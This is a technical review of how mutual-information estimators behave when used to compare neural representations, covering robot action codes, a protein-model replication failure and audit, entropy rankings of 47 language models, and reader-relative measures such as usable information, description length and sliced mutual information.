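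The MVP-LAM paper estimates the mutual information between models' codes and robot movements on a dataset of robot recordings, using KSG, MINE and the Barber–Agakov bound, which trains a model to predict the movement from the code. MVP-LAM scored higher than three earlier models under all three estimators. A linear predictor also recovered the movements with less error from MVP-LAM's codes than from those of UniVLA, the model that MVP-LAM modifies.

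The agreement matters because the three methods go wrong in different ways. For the ranking to be false, each would have to be biased towards MVP-LAM by more than the true gap. This could happen, since all three may extract information more easily from the same kind of code, but it is much less likely than one method failing alone.

Three matching rankings don't support a claim about the size of the difference, though. Lee and colleagues also say that their codes have 62% more mutual information with the movements than the earlier model's codes do. That figure is right only if the bias is the same percentage for both models, and matching rankings are no evidence of that. The comparison with the other two earlier models is weaker still, because the models look different distances ahead in the video. Lee and colleagues had to add up the movements over a different time span for each model, so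 each model's mutual information is with a different variable.

Their most controlled comparison is between versions of their own model. They kept the architecture and measuring procedure the same and removed one training ingredient at a time, either the videos of people or the objective that links two camera views. Each removal cut the KSG estimate from 1.10 to 0.50 or less and raised the linear predictor's error from 0.73 to 0.91 or more. Here there is at least good reason to expect similar biases, because the codes have the same format in every version.

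### A ratio that did not replicate

ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, provides a harder test. *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model loses information about complicated interactions between mutations across its layers. The study did most of what a careful reader would ask for, but its relative result still did not hold up.

Biologists call such interactions epistasis: the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. The data came from GB1, a small protein domain in which earlier researchers had measured the fitness of 149,361 variants, all changed at the same four positions. The study proceeds as follows:

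1. Choose one alternative amino acid at each of the four positions. Changing or not changing each position gives 16 variants, called a cube. The study uses 8,210 cubes.
2. Combine the 16 fitness values into 15 interaction coefficients: four for single positions (order 1), six for pairs (order 2), four for triples (order 3) and one for all four together (order 4).
3. Apply the same sums to ESM-2's activations at each of 31 stages, from the input embedding to the last layer. This gives 2,560 numbers per coefficient.
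4. For every stage and every coefficient, train a MINE critic to estimate the information that the 2,560 numbers carry about the measured coefficient.

With three random seeds, this takes 1,395 critics. The researchers first trained one critic on all the coefficients of the same order. It still gave positive information estimates after they mismatched the cubes, because it could use cues to which positions a coefficient belonged to. Training a separate critic for each coefficient removed this shortcut.

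Before using the critics on ESM-2, the researchers tested them on artificial data with 2,560 dimensions and known mutual information. The estimates were about zero when there was no information and rose with signal strength, but they were far too low for moderate and strong signals. The researchers therefore reported *retention*, the estimate at the last stage divided by the highest estimate at any stage, instead of absolute estimates. On artificial data with known retention, the critics' estimates put the cases in the right order.

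Their main result was a contrast, the average retention of orders 3 and 4 minus the average retention of orders 1 and 2. A negative value means that the model loses more of the complicated interactions. The first run gave −0.107. They then retrained all 1,395 critics with the same code, data and seeds, and evaluated the new critics with three ways of forming mismatched pairs:

| | First run | Replication, original pairing | Replication, rows reordered | Replication, random pairing |
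|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 0.960 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.912 |
| Order 2 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| Order 3 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| Order 4 | 0.808 | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| Contrast | −0.107 | −0.017 | −0.011 | +0.015 |

The effect shrank by 84%, and its sign depended on the pairing. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues conclude that they have no robust evidence either that ESM-2 selectively loses complicated interactions or that it keeps them equally well. An earlier robustness check, which removed every cube containing one common amino acid, had misleadingly shown an even stronger contrast of −0.184, but it also came from a single run.

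Most of the change came from order 4, where retention rose from 0.808 to 0.955. Order 4 has a single coefficient, so no others average out its errors. Noisier estimates also make the model appear to forget more, because retention divides by the largest of 31 estimates, which tends to be one that is too high. Suppose the true value is 0.8 nats at every stage, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 31 will average about 1.0, and retention will be near 0.8 although nothing was lost. If the standard deviation is 0.05, retention will be near 0.89.

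The seed-to-seed variance fits this explanation. In the first run it was 0.0238 for order 4 and 0.0060 for order 1. In the replication, order 4's variance dropped to 0.0140, about the same as orders 2 and 3, and its apparent loss mostly disappeared. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that noise caused the original contrast.

The critics themselves also differed between runs. Only 23% of the replicated critics stopped at the same training step as the originals. The critic whose estimate jumped from −0.064 to 0.623 had the largest discrepancy, so the researchers retrained it on two types of graphics processor. Two runs on an Nvidia V100 reproduced the first score exactly, and two on an H100 reproduced the second. They tested no other critic this way and had no record of the processor used in the first run, so they treat the hardware as a hypothesis, not an established cause.

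### Auditing the protein result

In November 2026 three of the four researchers published an audit, *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* In it, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues replaced the retention ratio with a difference at the last stage, the average estimate for orders 1 and 2 minus the average for orders 3 and 4. The two papers' contrasts have opposite sign conventions. A negative number in the October study means that the model keeps complicated interactions less well, while a positive number in the audit means that it carries less information about them.

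They computed the new contrast with MINE, InfoNCE, SMILE and a bounded version of MINE that clips the scores of both true and mismatched pairs. The table gives the contrast for each of three seeds and, where the audit lists them, the average estimates at the last stage in nats.

| Estimator | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Lower minus higher, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.209, 0.143, 0.284 |
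| Bounded MINE | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.204, 0.134, 0.172 |
| SMILE | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.225, 0.235, 0.172 |
| InfoNCE | – | – | – | – | −0.116, 0.041, 0.091 |

SMILE's estimates are 0.16 to 0.22 nats higher than MINE's in every order. Because this offset is nearly constant, it mostly cancels in the contrast, which averages 0.21 for both methods over the three seeds. InfoNCE's contrast, unlike theirs, changes sign with the seed. InfoNCE recovered a strong artificial signal, so it seems to fail only on the weaker signal in the real data.

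The pairing effect also cancels in a difference. To evaluate a trained critic, the original code forms mismatched pairs by shifting the list of test cubes by a fixed number of places. Because the list is sorted, a cube's new partner may still resemble its true one, which would make the two kinds of pair harder to tell apart. With this pairing, the MINE, bounded MINE and SMILE critics gave on average only 70% to 74% of their estimates with either alternative. An absolute estimate can therefore be about 30% lower because of a choice that few papers would mention. But for the replicated MINE critics, reordering the rows before the shift raised the estimates by similar amounts for the four orders (0.32, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.30 nats), so the average for the lower orders minus the average for the higher ones changes by less than 0.01.

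The difference was far more stable than the ratio. The standard deviation across seeds was 6% to 34% of the average for the new contrast and 54% to more than 1,400% for the old one, although the largest figure is mainly due to an average close to zero. In absolute terms, the old contrast varied by about 0.026 from seed to seed, more than the size of any of the three replicated contrasts.

Stability across seeds is evidence about random error, though, and only weak evidence about b(m). If MINE underestimates order 4 by more than order 1 for every seed, the contrast will be wrong in the same way every time. The October study warned that raw estimates for different coefficients are not directly comparable, which is why it divided each by its own peak. The audit acknowledges that the two contrasts answer different questions, and that a stable difference doesn't make retention stable.

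The best support for the new contrast comes from a method that doesn't estimate mutual information. Ridge regression, a linear prediction method with no random training, predicted the coefficients from ESM-2's activations with an average R² of 0.98 for order 1, 0.96 for order 2, 0.91 for order 3 and 0.82 for order 4. R² is the share of the variation that the prediction explains, and it falls with order as the critics' estimates do. The authors caution that complicated interactions may be harder to measure in the laboratory, which would lower their R² regardless of what the model had encoded.

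### Wider representations

The audit then tested whether the critics would work for two other protein models whose representations are wider, ProtT5 with 4,096 numbers and ESM-1v with 5,120. It used artificial data of the same width, with a single number hidden along one direction among all the others and noise added in every direction. The true mutual information is ½·ln(1 + g²) nats, where g is the strength of the signal. These are the results for 4,096 dimensions, averaged over three artificial datasets:

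| | g = 1 | g = 1.5 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value (nats) | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| MINE | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Bounded MINE | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 4.9 |
| SMILE | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 3.9 |
| Critic told the direction | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.8 |

All three blind critics ranked the stronger signal first, but they roughly halved the difference and nearly doubled the ratio or more. Their estimates were stable across seeds but missed most of the information. They also failed the test at 5,120 dimensions. To pass, a method's estimates had to exceed their own no-signal values by at least 0.05 nats for all six combinations of dataset and strength, and no blind method did this at either width.

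The last row comes from a control critic that received only the activations projected onto the true direction. It recovered nearly all the information, so the activations do contain the signal. But this critic didn't have to find the direction and also had only one input, so the control doesn't show which of these differences explains why the other critics fail.

A gap between the estimates for two models of different widths could therefore come from the critics alone. If one model has 2,560 dimensions and another has 4,096, the critic may miss more of the information in the wider one even if both contain the same amount. The October study had already left out comparisons between protein models because the critics failed calibration for ESM-1v and ProtT5.

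### The six-point checklist

The audit ends in a protocol for claims of the kind "the model keeps more of this than of that", when the evidence comes from trained critics:

1. Measure the estimates that the critic gives for deliberately mismatched data, and use them as a floor.
2. Check for shortcuts, for example by comparing one critic trained on pooled data with separate critics for each group.
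3. Measure how much the result varies across seeds, across complete reruns and across pairing methods.
4. Repeat the measurement with at least three independent combinations of seed and run before claiming a direction.
5. Evaluate the same trained critic with at least two pairing methods.
6. Report the direction only if it survives all of these checks.

Following the protocol would have kept the original −0.107 from being treated as a finding. A researcher comparing two language models or two image classifiers could follow most of it with little change. However, the study that produced the protocol used one protein and a handful of estimators, and did not test it elsewhere.

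The six steps do not fully test for bias. Steps 3 to 5 detect random error and sensitivity to pairing, and step 2 catches one kind of systematic error. No step requires the researcher to hide a known signal in data of the same width and sample size and measure how much of it the critic recovers, even though the stable estimators failed this test. The paper's conclusion does recommend such a test. For a comparison between models, it belongs in the list, with one artificial dataset per model, because it is the only check here that measures b(A) and b(B) separately.

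## A test case: comparing large language models by information

Conklin and colleagues' study of 47 language models is a harder test of relative comparison than the protein audit, because the models differ in width, depth, training data and developer. They accept that their method does not give the true entropy of a model's activations, but argue that the estimate is "useful for comparisons" if every model processes the same text under the same procedure.

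Even the true values could not rank these models. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a standard language model almost surely gives each prompt a different activation vector, so the vector determines the text so far, including the current token. The true mutual information between the vector and the current token therefore equals the token's entropy, which is the same for any two models that split text into tokens in the same way. Comparing such models by their estimates is useful only if the estimated difference is stable and reflects something real about the models.

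### Soft entropy, step by step

Ordinary binning is impractical for models of this size, because 50 intervals per unit take 50 times the memory. Conklin and colleagues used soft entropy, an estimator from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), which needs a single pass through the model. It works like this:

1. Run 10,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through the model. At each layer, take the activation vector for every token.
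2. Divide each vector by its length, which turns it into a point on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Draw 100 random directions, spread uniformly over the sphere.
4. For each activation vector, compute the cosine of its angle with each direction. Divide the cosines by a temperature ε and apply the softmax function, which turns the 100 results into positive weights that add up to 1. The nearest directions get the most weight.
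5. Average the weights over all tokens, which gives 100 probabilities.
6. Compute their entropy and divide it by log 100, the maximum, to get a number between 0 and 1.
7. Average this number over the layers.

Repeating steps 5 to 7 on only the vectors for one value of a label, such as the current token, gives the entropy for that value. The information about the label is the overall entropy minus the average of these entropies, weighted by how common each value is.

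A two-dimensional example with four directions (east, north, west and south) shows the arithmetic. Suppose the token "cat" always gives a vector pointing east, "dog" always gives one pointing west, and the two are equally common. With ε = 0.5, a "cat" vector gets weights of 0.776 for east, 0.105 each for north and south, and 0.014 for west, with an entropy of 1.05 bits. The average over both tokens has an entropy of 1.74 bits. The information is the difference, 0.69 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. With other temperatures the estimate changes:

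| Temperature ε | Estimated information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.69 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.96 bits |

If we picked one direction at random for each vector, using the weights as probabilities, this would be the exact mutual information between the token and the chosen direction. The random choice is noise that exists only in the analysis, and the temperature acts like a kernel width.

### A temperature for each width

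In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Wide models therefore produce cosines close to zero, and at a fixed temperature the weights computed from them are nearly equal.

The thesis used 50 directions and a fixed setting equivalent to ε = 0.01 on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with widths from 128 to 5,120. After division by ε, the cosines have a standard deviation of 8.8 in the narrowest model and 1.4 in the widest. In the widest model, a single vector spreads its weight so evenly that its entropy is about three quarters of the maximum. The entropy of a layer cannot be lower than the average entropy of its individual vectors, so a wide model gets a high estimate regardless of what it has learned.

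*Information Structure in Mappings* found that layer entropy rose steadily with model size, but it warns against comparing models of different widths this way. With every activation vector cut into pieces of 32 units, so that all models had the same dimension, entropy fell in the largest models, and that of the 12-billion-parameter model nearly matched that of the smallest.

Conklin and colleagues instead choose a temperature for each width. With m directions, the rule is

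ε ≈ 1/√(2d · log m)

The softmax blurs each vector into a patch on the sphere. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a patch and a uniform distribution over the sphere is about 1/(2dε²), where d is the width, and this is the largest value the blurred data can reach. The estimator ranges from 0 to log m. Setting the two maxima equal gives the rule ε = 1/√(2d log m). For m = 100, ε is 0.0103 at a width of 1,024 and 0.0051 at a width of 4,096, and the cosines divided by ε have a standard deviation of about 3 at any width.

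This removes the bias that comes from width alone. But it is still one choice of blur, and changing the blur can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did for networks A and B.

### Tokens, bigrams and the ratio called optimality

Conklin and colleagues estimate how much information a model's activations carry about the input X, the text up to and including the current token, and call this complexity. They also estimate the information about the output Y, the text that follows, and call this expressivity. Long passages almost never repeat, so the labels are short sequences. At the token level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. At the bigram level, X is the last two tokens and Y is the next two, and so on up to four tokens (quadgrams). The activation vector always belongs to a single token, however long the labels are.

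They call the ratio of the two optimality:

optimality = I(T;Y) / I(X;T)

The data processing inequality implies that the ratio should not exceed 1. A model with a ratio of 1 would keep only the input information that helps to predict what comes next. The paper treats the line where the two quantities are equal as the information bottleneck bound, but notes that the true limit can be stricter.

Another measure, preference information, is the information that the activations carry about which of two answers to a prompt is marked as preferred. It uses 10,000 examples from Tulu, a dataset of such answer pairs.

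### Training curves and 47 models

OLMo2 is a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the output rose first, then information about the input fell as prediction error levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path towards the line. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line.

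Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models struggle to compress, but in their Pythia results the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still adding information late in training. They attribute this to too little training, since the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and even the smallest OLMo2 model was trained on 4 trillion. If so, the pattern depends on a model's size relative to its training data, and comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

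For the 47 finished models, they computed rank correlations with the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The first three rows show token-level results.

| Measure | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 |
| Ratio of output to input (optimality) | 0.52 |
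| Preference information | 0.76 |

On individual benchmarks, optimality predicted performance in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, but not in instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07. Preference information predicted instruction following with a correlation of 0.39.

Preference information is also the most reliable of the four estimates, because there are only two labels, each with thousands of examples. Its meaning is less clear because, as Conklin and colleagues point out, Tulu's raters often preferred the more correct answer. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones may therefore score highly on both measures in the correlation. Training models to follow instructions after the main training phase consistently raised preference information in the Llama models, so part of the 0.76 correlation could come from a difference between models with and without that training.

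### What the robustness tests cover

Conklin and colleagues tested three choices, all on the training curves of OLMo2 models:

- They replaced the web text with Tulu and with MMLU, a set of exam questions. Both gave higher information, but the two phases remained.
- They used 50 random directions instead of 100. The estimates rose slightly and the shape of the curve stayed the same.
- They weighted all labels equally instead of by frequency, and again saw both phases.

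None of the tests covers the ranking of the 47 models, and none uses another temperature or estimator. A curve for one model is a much easier case than a ranking, because the width, number of layers and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) stay the same throughout.

Models given the same text can still have different labels, because their tokenisers may split it differently. If one tokeniser keeps "forgetting" as one token and another splits it into "forget" and "ting", X is a different variable for each model, with a different entropy. Models in the same family usually share a tokeniser, so this bias may raise or lower the estimates for a whole family together.

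Conklin and colleagues also cite the thesis as evidence that soft entropy converges to the true entropy. The thesis tested soft entropy on normal distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, where a formula gives the true differential entropy. The errors were small, and the estimates generally fell between those from binning, which were too low, and clustering, which were too high. But those dimensions are far below the 4,096 or 5,120 of a large language model. The language model study also lacks a step that the thesis needed. Doubling every value of a normal distribution raises its differential entropy by one bit per dimension, but soft entropy doesn't change because it ignores length. Any information about scale must have come from the bin widths that the thesis used to convert one kind of entropy into the other.

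### Why some estimates cross the bound

At the quadgram level, some models have a ratio above 1. Conklin and colleagues explain that most quadgrams are rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and that all the models have ratios so close to 1 that a small error can put one above it.

Rare labels also pull every model towards the line. If each quadgram occurs only once in the sample, the conditional entropy for a label is the entropy of a single vector's weights. Averaging over the input labels then gives the same number as averaging over the output labels, because both averages run over the same vectors. The two information estimates are therefore equal, and their ratio is exactly 1 for any model, even an untrained one.

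Real quadgrams sometimes repeat, so the effect is partial, but it grows with label length. Conklin and colleagues found that longer labels gave ratios closer to 1 and took this as a sign that training pushes models to represent tokens in context, but sparse data would produce the same trend. They also found that token, bigram and trigram estimates begin to settle by 5,000 passages, which limits the problem for those labels but doesn't show how large it is. Running an untrained copy of each model would show how much of the ratio comes from the labels alone.

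The bound is also not guaranteed when labels are short. The data processing inequality applies if X is everything the model has read, but short labels leave out earlier text that affects the activation vector. After "The capital of France is", a late layer's vector may point towards "Paris" and retain little information about "is". Its direction could then carry more information about the next token than about the current one, so the ratio could exceed 1 even without sampling error.

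### How many independent models?

The p-values for the correlations assume that the 47 models are independent. Models from one family share much of their data, architecture and training recipe, so a family whose models all have high ratios and high scores may provide little more evidence than a single model.

To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation of −0.38 needs about 28 independent models, one of 0.52 needs about 16, and one of 0.76 needs about 8. If each of the six families counted as one independent model, a rank correlation would have to reach 0.89. The real number of independent models is somewhere between 6 and 47, so the result for preference information is fairly safe and the one for input information is doubtful. Conklin and colleagues also report correlations that adjust for the number of parameters, but not for family. A stronger test would check whether the ranking holds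 within each family, or whether a relationship fitted to five families predicts the sixth.

*Information Structure in Mappings* has a cleaner design because it compares 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, that differ only in random seed. Width, data and tokeniser therefore can't explain any difference between them. Overall entropy did not significantly predict performance on either of two language tasks (correlations of 0.04 and −0.15). The share of information devoted to context did predict performance on a task about the relation between two sentences (0.41), and the share devoted to single tokens predicted performance on classifying a sentence's sentiment (0.25).

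The thesis reports p-values below 0.001 and of 0.005 for these two results. These values are consistent with treating the five fine-tuning runs of each of the 25 models as separate data points, for a total of 125. With 25 points, the same correlations would have p-values of about 0.04 and 0.23. Averaging each model's five runs might strengthen the correlations, so the effects may be real, but the reported p-values overstate the evidence for them.

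### What vector length and layer averages hide

Soft entropy discards the length of each activation vector. Conklin and colleagues defend this as standard practice and cite evidence that length mostly encodes how frequent a word is. Language models also rescale their vectors before most computations, so the later layers respond largely to direction. But length strongly affects the other commonly used estimator for these models.

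*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computed matrix-based entropy at every layer of several language models. It used plain dot products between the activation vectors of the tokens in a prompt, so long vectors count for more. In the Pythia models, entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. Among models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models, and it grew during training. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT, and the curve was flatter for Mamba, which processes text through a running state.

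In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the dip to a single token. In the middle layers, the vector for the marker that opens a text becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer than before. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The matrix-based entropy is log₂ 500, or 8.97 bits. If the first vector grows to length 1,000, the entropy falls to 0.01 bits, although the other 499 vectors are unchanged. Soft entropy is the same in both cases.

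Removing the first layer's main contribution to that one vector in Llama3-8B confirmed the cause. The vector's length stayed close to that of the others, and entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. So a single token can make a model appear strongly compressed under one estimator and uncompressed under the other.

Averaging over layers also hides the shape of the curve, so a model with a deep dip in the middle can have the same average as a model with a flat curve. The dip matters in practice because different layers suit different tasks, and an average gives them equal weight. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers beat the final layer by 2% to 16% on average over 32 tasks that use activations to classify, group or rank texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that middle layers did better on such tasks, while next-word prediction improved all the way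 to the last layer.

Layer profiles also vary between models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) measured matrix-based entropy in two models to choose layers for a method that speeds up text generation. In Llama3.1-8B, entropy started high, fell sharply and peaked again around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it went from high to low to high, peaking at layer 28. Because the first layer of Llama3.1-8B scored so high, the researchers required the chosen layer to be in the second half of the network.

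Other estimators give different profiles across layers. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small network to turn the activations of Llama 3.2-1B into binary codes and measured the entropy of the codes. Deeper layers carried more information, with no dip in the middle. But this study compared 262,144 sentences at one token position at a time, while the dip appears when comparing tokens within a single prompt, so the two results measure different kinds of variation. The rise is consistent with the data processing inequality because each position also receives information from earlier positions. *Exploring Information Processing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a nearest-neighbour estimator on an emotion-recognition task and found that information about the input fell from about layer 12 to layer 28.

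The Pythia models allow the most direct check, because both soft entropy and matrix-based entropy have been estimated for them. Both measures fell during training in the 410-million-parameter model, matrix-based entropy steadily in the middle layers and soft entropy, averaged over all layers, in the later part of training. For GPT-2, however, *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* reports that matrix-based entropy suggested repeated cycles of memorising and compressing instead of a single shift from one phase to the other.

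How soft entropy changes with model size depends on which version is used. When averaged over whole layers at a fixed temperature, it rises with model size, while the dip in matrix-based entropy deepens. When computed on 32-unit pieces of each layer, it falls in the largest models, which is closer to the matrix-based result. Nobody has yet published the ranking of the 47 models under a second estimator.

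## Measures defined relative to a stated reader or view

A second estimator could test the ranking of the 47 language models, but it would not make their true mutual information differ. Some researchers have therefore replaced mutual information with a narrower quantity, such as how well a linear classifier can predict a label from the representation. This quantity can be finite and differ between models, but it depends on the reader, the procedure that extracts the information.

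### Why lossless models all tie

Researchers often study language models with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treated probing as estimating the mutual information I(T;Y), where T is the representation of a sentence X and Y is the property. They proved that if no two sentences share a representation, I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) whatever the model, because X and T determine each other.

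Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, assuming that its representations are unique. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues supports the same assumption for models that generate text from left to right. The proof also covers models with random starting weights, so an untrained model scores the same as the best trained one.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text in practice. Their algorithm works through the prompt one position at a time, trying tokens until the model's activation vector matches the observed one. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the difficulty as one of computing the input efficiently, since only one input fits the activations.

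Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train to estimate I(T;Y). A probe's average log loss is never below H(Y|T), so H(Y) minus the loss is a lower bound on I(T;Y), and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that performed best on validation data.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the estimated uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits given its BERT vector and 0.39 bits given its fastText vector. In Basque, it was 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.29 for fastText. A word's BERT vector determines the word, and therefore its fastText vector, so it must contain at least as much information about part of speech. Yet the estimated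 information was higher for BERT in only five of the eleven languages, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. It concludes that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily information can be extracted.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one. The researcher first chooses a family V of predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes a representation t and gives a probability f\[t](y) to every label y. It can also make a prediction with no input, written ∅. Then:

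H_V(Y|T) = lowest average of −log₂ f\[t](y) that any f in V can reach

H_V(Y|∅) = lowest average of −log₂ f\[∅](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|T)

Usable information, I_V, is the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when the reader sees T. The family of predictors V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, I_V is R² times the variance of Y. The ridge regression check on ESM-2 therefore came close to measuring usable information.

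Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, a and b, and the label is their parity, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Model A stores the pair (a, b). Model B stores the pair (parity, b). Either pair determines the other, so both models hold 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label.

A linear reader computes w₁·(first number) + w₂·(second number) + c and converts the result into a probability. In model A, parity is 1 for half of the inputs with a = 1 and half of those with a = 0, and likewise for b, so neither bit alone helps predict parity. Because the loss is convex, no weighted sum of the two helps either. The best linear reader predicts 50% every time, and its loss is 1 bit per label, the same as with no input. In model B, a weight of 10 on the first number and a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 give the correct label a probability of 99.3%. The loss is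 then 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring it as close to zero as we like.

A reader with one small hidden layer can compute a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1), which equals the parity, so it also gets the full bit from A.

| Reader | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Any function (true mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One hidden layer with two ReLU units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
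| Only checks whether the two stored bits differ | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last reader fails on model B because comparing the parity with b gives back a, and a alone says nothing about the parity.

Processing can create usable information. For example, a network layer that turned A's pair into B's would raise the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much Shannon information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it until the message is decrypted. A rise from one layer to the next would prove that a mutual information estimate is wrong, but usable information should rise through the layers of a good classifier.

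Estimating usable information means training a predictor from V and measuring its loss. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks like 1/√N for families that are not too complex. For a linear reader with limited weight size, and activation vectors and targets of length at most 1, an estimate from 10,000 examples is within 0.35 nats of the true value with 95% probability. The bound depends on the length of the vectors but not on the width of the layer. If the vectors can have length 50, the same formula allows an error of about 150 nats, which is too large to be useful. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 restores the smaller bound, but it also weakens the reader, because the theorem caps the weights and so they cannot grow to compensate.

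### Description length

A large enough network reads the parity from both models, even if it needs far more examples to learn it from A. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as well. They imagine a sender who has the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. In the version they call the online code:

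1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels, from the same random seed.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
4. Both sides retrain on everything so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount of data each time, until the receiver has all the labels.

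A probe that learns the rule from few examples needs fewer bits to encode every later block. Computing this code takes ten training runs, on mostly small subsets that add up to about one full dataset. The alternative, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It needs a Bayesian probe, with a probability distribution over each weight, and Voita and Titov trained theirs for 200 epochs.

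They tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with real part-of-speech tags and with a control task from Hewitt and Liang that gives each word a random tag. The description lengths below, in kilobits, are for the online code:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
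| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

A probe on layer 0 predicts random tags more accurately than real ones. Description length gives the opposite ranking, because the probe has to memorise the random tags word by word. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changes with the random seed, while description length separates them clearly with all five seeds.

Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 test with ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the random tags ahead in eight of them, and description length in none. This is good evidence that description length is robust to small changes of reader, but all ten probes had one or two hidden layers, so a linear reader could still rank models differently. Description length also depends on the number of labels, because a larger dataset spreads the bits needed to learn the task over more of them. Comparing two models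 therefore requires using the same labelled examples for both.

### Sliced mutual information

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, restrict the view of the data instead of the predictor. They draw a random direction θ in the input space and another, φ, in the activation space, project each variable onto its direction, and compute the mutual information between the two resulting numbers. Sliced mutual information is the average over all pairs of directions:

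SI(X;T) = average over θ and φ of I(θ·X; φ·T)

Each term involves only two numbers, so it is much easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information. With m random pairs of directions and n samples, the expected error is at most M/(2√m) + δ(n), where M is the largest information in any pair of projections and δ(n) is the error of the two-number estimator, roughly 1/√n for smooth densities. If M is 2 nats, 1,000 pairs of directions reduce M/(2√m) to about 0.03 nats. For ordinary mutual information, the error shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d counts the dimensions of both variables, so halving it when d = 20 takes about a million times as many samples.

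Goldfeld and Greenewald use a small example to show that processing can raise sliced mutual information too. Let the representation be two independent standard normal numbers, and let the label be the first of them. The true mutual information is infinite. If the network multiplies the second number by a, the sliced value is log₂(1 + 1/a) bits, which gives 1 bit for a = 1, 1.58 bits for a = 0.5 and 3.46 bits for a = 0.1. Shrinking the irrelevant number makes the relevant one easier to see in a random projection, which they present as an advantage for finding useful features. It is a problem for comparing models, because a later layer could undo the shrinking exactly. They warn that sliced mutual information is not a proxy for mutual information and that the gap between the two can be unbounded.

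Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, make a stronger case against sliced mutual information. They take two normally distributed vectors whose matching coordinates are correlated. As the correlation approaches 1, the true mutual information goes to infinity, but the sliced value given by their formula levels off at 0.059 nats in 10 dimensions and 0.005 nats in 100. Sliced values for layers of different widths are therefore not comparable, however many samples the researcher collects.

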